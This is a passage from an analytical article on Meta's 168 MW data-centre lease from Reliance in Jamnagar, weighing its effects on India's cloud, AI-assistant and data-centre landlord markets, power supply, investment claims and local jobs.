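| Meta | Jamnagar | 168 MW, with an option to expand | Undisclosed | Reliance | Leased | Due by about June 2028 |

The amounts aren't directly comparable. The $17.5 billion Microsoft announced in December 2025 includes training and running costs. Amazon promised that month to spend more than $35 billion in India by 2030, but this covers all its businesses, including online shopping and deliveries.

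Google's $15 billion looks small for a full gigawatt in India, which would cost about $32 billion at the earlier estimate of $32 million per megawatt, including servers. Google may therefore fill part of the space after 2030, or its partners may pay for the buildings. If Google bought only the servers, $15 billion would equip about 600 MW.

It is also unclear who will own those buildings. *Google to begin work on its data centre hub in Andhra Pradesh* (2026) reports that the state handed the land to Raiden Infotech, a Google subsidiary. Google therefore seems to have more control over its site than Meta will in Jamnagar.

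The two sites should open at about the same time. N. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, which includes Visakhapatnam, has announced that Google's data centre will open on 15 August 2028 (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). That is India's Independence Day, so politics may have influenced the choice of date. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) says only the first phase will open that year. If Reliance keeps to its schedule, Meta could have its 168 MW two months before Google's site opens.

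### Selling cloud services

Google describes its hub as a source of computing power for start-ups and large companies. A bank in Mumbai that wants to run its fraud checks on rented servers can choose among Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and will have the same options after the Jamnagar site opens.

Meta could enter India's cloud market through its joint venture with Reliance or by renting out surplus computing power, some of which could be in Jamnagar. But Indian companies usually want storage, databases and technical support from a cloud provider, as well as AI chips, and Amazon has spent 20 years building these services. Meta would therefore compete at most for customers who only want to run AI models.

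The lease doesn't take much data-centre space away from cloud companies. Reliance is designing the building for Meta, so it probably wouldn't have built the same 168 MW for another customer on the same schedule.

### Winning users for AI assistants

Meta competes directly with OpenAI and Google for AI assistant users. OpenAI has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India. India is Meta AI's top market, though ThePrint gives no user figure.

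Meta, OpenAI and Google have mostly competed in India on price and on how easily people can reach their AI assistants. Meta AI is free and already inside WhatsApp. In late 2025, OpenAI made its cheaper paid plan, ChatGPT Go, free for a year in India, and Google began giving many Jio customers 18 months of its paid Gemini plan. The location of the servers is unlikely to affect which of these offers people choose.

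Answering ordinary questions from Indian users would take Meta much less than 168 MW. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT question used about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, if 100 million people each asked ten questions a day, the answers would take about 340,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 14 MW. The peak would be higher, because most people ask during the day, but it would still fit easily within Jamnagar's capacity.

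At present, how much free use Meta can offer in India depends more on how many chips it has worldwide than on the Jamnagar site. AI agents could change that. If a task given to an agent used 100 times as much electricity as a chatbot question (an invented figure), and 100 million people each gave it one task a day, average power demand would be 142 MW. The Jamnagar site could then determine how much free use Meta can offer.

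OpenAI has a clearer reason than Meta to want servers in India. It says the Tata capacity is designed to keep customers' data in the country, which is known as data residency. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Tata Tie-Up Puts 100 MW of AI Compute on the Table* calls local computing a "door-opener" for government work and regulated industries. Meta could use Jamnagar the same way for its business agents, but it has presented the site mainly as part of its global network.

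### Sites, power and chips

Meta competes with the cloud companies for places to put servers. The rating agency Crisil expects India to add about 6 GW of data centre capacity by March 2030, three-quarters of it in Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030* (2026). Data centre capacity in those cities would then equal around 80%, 60% and 20% of their current peak power demand, respectively.

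An electricity company can't easily serve that much new demand in a few years. In Visakhapatnam, it would have to nearly double the capacity that now serves the city's homes and factories. A data centre company that applies late for power could finish its building before electricity is available.

Meta avoids the most crowded data-centre locations by going to Jamnagar. Its landlord there, Reliance, is building its own solar farm and power line, which could give Meta an advantage over rivals if Reliance finishes them. IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that reliable power has overtaken land as the main constraint on data centres in India.

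Google's data centre project in Visakhapatnam also faces opposition. Construction was "in full swing" in August, and builders had cut a hillside above the site into terraces, but environmentalists were creating hurdles, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Stanciuc's *Google’s $15bn India data centre is running into water and wildlife* (2026) reports protests and court challenges over the project's water use and the wildlife sanctuary next door. A long delay to Google's project would make Jamnagar more attractive to other tenants, though Reliance could face similar objections.

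The lease makes almost no difference to competition for chips. Meta buys them for all its data centres, and if it didn't put them in Jamnagar, it would probably put them in Texas or Louisiana. Much the same is true of transformers and cooling equipment, except that Reliance has to find them instead of Meta.

The 168 MW site in Meta's deal with Reliance would have equalled 61% of India's AI data-centre capacity in 2025, which Wood Mackenzie puts at 275 MW. The consultancy expects that capacity to reach 6,546 MW by 2030, so the site's share would fall to less than 3%.

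### The contest between landlords

Most of India's data centres are small. In June, 33 operators had 147 data centres with a total capacity of 1,789 MW in the country's seven largest markets, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in Prokerala's *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June* (2026). That is an average of 12 MW per data centre and 54 MW per operator. Meta is leasing three times the average operator's total capacity.

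New data centres are getting bigger. Projects above 50 MW make up 55% of planned capacity in the main markets, according to IANS's *India's data centre pipeline shifts towards larger facilities* (2026). This favours companies that can pay for a large building years before collecting rent, especially those that also produce electricity.

Adani is the company most comparable to Reliance. It has ports, power stations and some of India's largest solar farms, and it plans to invest $100 billion by 2035, according to Outlook Business's *Meta Platforms partners Reliance Industries to build its first AI-ready data centre*. It has already started work on a site several times the size of Meta's, with Google as a customer.

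Tata has less electricity to offer but knows many corporate customers through TCS. According to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026), TCS's HyperVault unit secured 264 acres in Hyderabad in September for a campus of up to 1 GW. HyperVault and its partners expect it to cost up to ₹70,000 crore; The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026) gives the cost in dollars. HyperVault will build in phases as customers sign up, so the campus may end up smaller than 1 GW.

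Specialist operators such as Sify have more experience running data centres than Reliance but much less money. Sify's revenue was about ₹4,000 crore ($420 million) in the year to March 2025. A 500 MW project would be an enormous risk for Sify unless a tenant had already signed.

Data-centre landlords such as Reliance also compete with their own customers. The property consultancy JLL expects large technology companies to build 1.4 GW for themselves by 2029, or nearly 30% of new capacity (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029*, 2026). JLL forecasts 4.4 GW of growth in total, which would leave about 3 GW for landlords. Meta's 168 MW is between 5% and 6% of that, which is a good start for Reliance but far from a dominant position.

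It is hard to tell whether tenants can bargain with landlords or have to take whatever space is available, because estimates of the vacancy rate differ widely. JLL puts it at a record low of 2.8%, while Cushman & Wakefield puts it at 14.9%. The two consultancies probably count different buildings.

Crisil finds that data centres cost about a fifth less to develop in India than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets, and that rents are 30–35% lower, partly because power is cheaper. Landlords therefore seem to pass on a good part of their savings to tenants, which makes it more likely that Meta, and not only Reliance, benefits from India's low construction costs.

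### What a large tenant gives Reliance

Rent from Meta of $200 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, would add less than 1% to the $21.5 billion a year that Reliance earns before interest, tax and depreciation. But the income would be steady, and Meta is very unlikely to miss a payment.

A signed lease also makes it easier for Reliance to borrow, because the bank doesn't have to guess whether the building will have a tenant. Suppose a bank lends Reliance 70% of the assumed $1.68 billion cost of the building, or about $1.18 billion, at 8% interest. Meta's rent would cover the first year's interest of $94 million twice.

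Crisil reports that data-centre contracts in India now usually last 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12, and that customers have already committed to nearly half of the upcoming capacity. It also warns that landlords have little record so far of tenants renewing. Lenders can therefore be confident about the first contract, but less so about the building's value once that contract ends.

Reliance could easily borrow $1.18 billion without Meta's help. The lease would help Reliance more if it put its data centres into a separate company and sold part of that company to pension funds or other investors, who like long contracts with rich tenants. Reliance hasn't announced such a plan for Jamnagar.

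Reliance's most valuable benefit from the deal may be having Meta as a reference customer. The companies' joint statement, quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), presents Reliance as a "single-window solutions provider" for large AI data centres, and Reliance can now tell other companies that Meta examined its plans and signed. eWeek describes OpenAI's contract as similar proof for HyperVault, which had also raised $1 billion from the investment firm TPG.

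But Reliance has so far only signed Meta as a customer. Microsoft or Amazon would learn much more from seeing the Jamnagar data centre run through a summer and a monsoon than from the contract, and that won't be possible before 2028. If Reliance delivered late to Meta, they would have a reason to choose Adani instead.

### Reliance's $110 billion plan

Reliance has said it will invest $110 billion in AI infrastructure over seven years, an average of $15.7 billion a year. It spent $4.1 billion on all its capital projects between April and June, which is about the same annual rate. To meet that commitment, it would have to roughly double its capital spending, cut back elsewhere or bring in partners.

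At $32 million per megawatt, including servers, $110 billion would pay for about 3.4 GW. Reliance's own first 120 MW and the 168 MW for Meta total 288 MW, or about 8% of that. The plan may also include solar farms and other power projects, which would leave less money for computing capacity.

Reliance also plans to build outside Jamnagar. Digital Connexion, its venture with the investment firm Brookfield and the American data-centre landlord Digital Realty, announced in November 2025 that it would spend $11 billion on a 1 GW campus in Visakhapatnam by 2030. Reliance would then compete there with Adani, which is building for Google in the same city.

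Meta is one of several American companies that work with Reliance. Google bought 7.7% of Jio Platforms for $4.5 billion in 2020, the same year Meta bought its stake. In August 2025 Google and Reliance announced that Google would build a Google Cloud site in Jamnagar for Reliance's own use. Microsoft and Jio announced a ten-year partnership in 2019, starting with two data centres that could hold up to 7.5 MW of equipment. Meta's site will have more than 20 times that capacity.

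Reliance's ties to both Meta and Google give it some protection if one partner's AI falls behind. Meta has little reason to expect special treatment from Reliance, its landlord, which also helps Google.

### When the landlord is also a rival

Reliance plans its own AI services for consumers, businesses and farmers in 22 Indian languages, according to *Reliance AGM 2026* (Yadav, 2026). A farmer who asks Reliance's assistant about crop prices might otherwise have asked Meta AI on WhatsApp. Small businesses that use Reliance's tools to answer customers might not pay for Meta's business agents.

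As Meta's landlord, Reliance would know how much electricity Meta was using, when new racks arrived and whether Meta wanted to expand. A jump in power use six months before a product launch would be useful information for a competitor. Contracts usually forbid a landlord to pass on such information, though such terms are hard to enforce inside one group of companies. Owning the building wouldn't let Reliance read users' messages, because Meta can encrypt its data and lock its server rooms.

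Expansion is the bigger risk for Meta. Suppose Reliance has power for another 200 MW in 2029, and both Meta and Reliance's own AI business want it. A binding option would give Meta priority, but if the option is vague, Reliance could serve itself first or lease the space to Google at a higher price.

Reliance's Jio gives its customers Google's Gemini plan for free, even though Meta owns a larger stake in Jio than Google does. This suggests that Reliance will work with whichever company offers it the best terms for each product. Reliance still has a reason to look after Meta's servers, since poor service would damage its reputation with every other possible tenant.

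Reliance is both a supplier to Meta and a competitor, and Meta's best protection is being able to get computing capacity elsewhere. Their deal isn't exclusive, and most of Meta's computing will remain in the United States. OpenAI is in a similar position with TCS, which also sells AI services to companies. It is fairly normal for Indian conglomerates with dozens of businesses to supply a customer and compete with it.

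Their joint venture is too small to change these incentives much. Outlook Business puts the two companies' combined investment in it at ₹855 crore (about $90 million), which is around 2% of the estimated cost of the Jamnagar servers.

### Reports of other Meta leases

The reported 500 MW lease from Sify in Visakhapatnam would make Meta a much bigger competitor for sites in India. With Jamnagar, Meta would have 668 MW, about two-thirds of what Google plans.

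The expected cost of Tata's new HyperVault campus in Hyderabad is another reason to doubt that Sify's reported budget of ₹15,266 crore covers 500 MW. HyperVault expects to spend up to ₹70 crore per megawatt, while Sify's budget works out to about ₹31 crore. At ₹70 crore per megawatt, Sify's budget would build about 218 MW.

Reliance described Jamnagar as Meta's first built-to-suit capacity in India. If that is accurate, Meta had not signed a built-to-suit lease with Sify by June 2026, although the two could have been negotiating or have agreed on a standard building. A standard building probably would not suit 500 MW of AI computing, so a preliminary agreement seems the likeliest explanation.

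The same wording does not rule out smaller leases. Meta may already rent ordinary space in Indian data centres, for example to house servers that store copies of popular videos. Reports from 2024 that it was looking at a Reliance site in Chennai would fit this, but neither company has confirmed a lease there.

### Did $400 billion flow into Indian AI?

TNW wrote in June that Indian AI had received more than $400 billion within twelve months, mainly for data centres and electricity. It gave no source or breakdown. At $32 million per megawatt, that would pay for more than 12 GW of data centres, nearly seven times India's current capacity.

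Estimates of India's capacity vary, but none comes near 12 GW today:

| Estimate | Operating | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Indian government | 1.57 GW in August 2026 | Nearly 8 GW by 2030 |
| JLL | 1.6 GW in June 2026 | 6 GW by 2029 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1.79 GW in June 2026 | 5.65 GW by 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2.2 GW in 2025 | 12 GW by 2030 |

IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026) reports the government's figures from an official factsheet. Cushman & Wakefield's forecast is the sum of its figures for operating, unfinished and planned sites. Even Wood Mackenzie's forecast, the highest, doesn't reach 12 GW until 2030.

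The $400 billion figure is almost certainly a total of announced investments. Reliance has pledged $110 billion, Adani $100 billion, Amazon $35 billion, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Google $15 billion, which add up to about $278 billion. That is close to the "over $270 billion" that Outlook Business expects technology companies and Indian groups to invest over five to seven years. A few more pledges would bring the total to $400 billion. But Adani's plan runs until 2035, and Amazon's includes warehouses.

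Announcements of this size are common in India. Naidu said in November that Andhra Pradesh alone had attracted investment proposals worth ₹32.49 lakh crore, about $340 billion, since June 2024. The state also expected to sign 303 memorandums of understanding, which usually commit companies to very little, at one summit. These were worth about $105 billion, which the $340 billion total may already include.

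Signed contracts are worth far less. If customers have committed to half of the 6 GW that Crisil expects, those 3 GW would cost about $97 billion, including servers. Companies would spend this over several years, some of it after 2028.

Actual spending was lower still. Cushman & Wakefield counted 178 MW of new capacity in India in the first half of 2026 and another 509 MW under construction. If India added capacity at the first-half pace for a full year, and companies had paid for everything under construction, the cost would be about $28 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the new data centres hold ordinary servers and the unfinished ones are mostly empty.

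New power stations wouldn't close the gap. India added more than 40 GW of solar and wind capacity in 2025, which would cost around $30 billion at an assumed $0.7 million per megawatt, but most of that electricity goes to homes and factories.

The consultancy Knight Frank counts even less capacity under construction. *India's data centre pipeline reaches 8.33 GW driven by AI adoption* (Prokerala, 2026) reports Knight Frank's June figures as 0.32 GW under construction, 2.92 GW committed and 5.41 GW at an early stage. The 8.33 GW in the headline is the sum of the last two figures, so it includes no capacity under construction.

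India's data centre capacity has quadrupled from about 375 MW in 2020, but companies probably spent less than $40 billion in the year to June.

### More capacity for India, or more foreign servers?

Supporters of these projects argue that India needs the capacity and will learn from building it. Cushman & Wakefield counts about 825,000 people for every megawatt in operation, which makes India one of the least-supplied markets in the region. Data centres also bring work for builders, electricians and equipment makers.

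Google has made the most detailed promises. It plans to train more than 1,000 people around Visakhapatnam in trades such as welding and running data centres, and more than 1,200 students and teachers in cloud computing and AI. It also says it will favour local suppliers. According to Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026), the company says its average project employs about 4,200 construction workers a year for three to five years, then hundreds of specialists on site. It also says each permanent job supports nine others nearby.

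These are a company's figures for its own project, and an average from other countries may not fit Visakhapatnam. Tata's estimate is lower, at around 7,000 direct and indirect jobs for the full 1 GW campus in Hyderabad, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). At the same rate, Meta's 168 MW would bring about 1,200 jobs, some of them temporary. Telangana, the state that includes Hyderabad, competed with five other states for Tata's project, so a state may also give up some of the benefit through the subsidies it offers to win a project.

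Critics see foreign companies using Indian electricity and land for work that mostly benefits people elsewhere. They have a good argument, given how the money would be spent. JLL estimates that India's data centres need $110 billion by 2029, of which $88 billion (80%) is for servers and other IT equipment. India imports nearly all advanced AI chips, so much of that $88 billion would go to foreign suppliers.

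The Jamnagar data centre would cost Meta an estimated $1.12 billion a year. About $274 million of that, or roughly a quarter, would go to Reliance for rent and electricity. The rest would go on servers, most of which will probably come from abroad. Under Meta's present plans, Indian start-ups won't be able to rent those servers, whereas Google's hub and Reliance's own 120 MW of capacity are meant for Indian customers.

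The extra demand for electricity is tiny nationally but could be large locally. At full power, Meta's site would use less than 0.1% of the roughly 1,800 billion kilowatt-hours India generates each year. India's Central Electricity Authority expects data centres to need up to 17 GW by 2031–32, which would take about 8% of today's generation if they drew that much all year. Cities like Visakhapatnam would feel the strain much sooner, and activists there want a halt to new data centres across the state until there is more evidence of their effects.

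Companies can reduce some of the strain their data centres put on local water and power. Google chose air cooling in Visakhapatnam after its assessment found that local water was under pressure, and it says it pays in full for the grid upgrades its sites need. In Jamnagar, using seawater and a dedicated solar supply would let Meta take little from local water and power supplies.

On its own, Meta's site is closer to what the critics describe, because it will mainly supply computing to a foreign company and employ few people. It could help India most through Reliance, which could use what it learns and the profit from Meta's rent to build capacity for Indian companies. Reliance has plans to do that, but the announced lease terms don't require it to.
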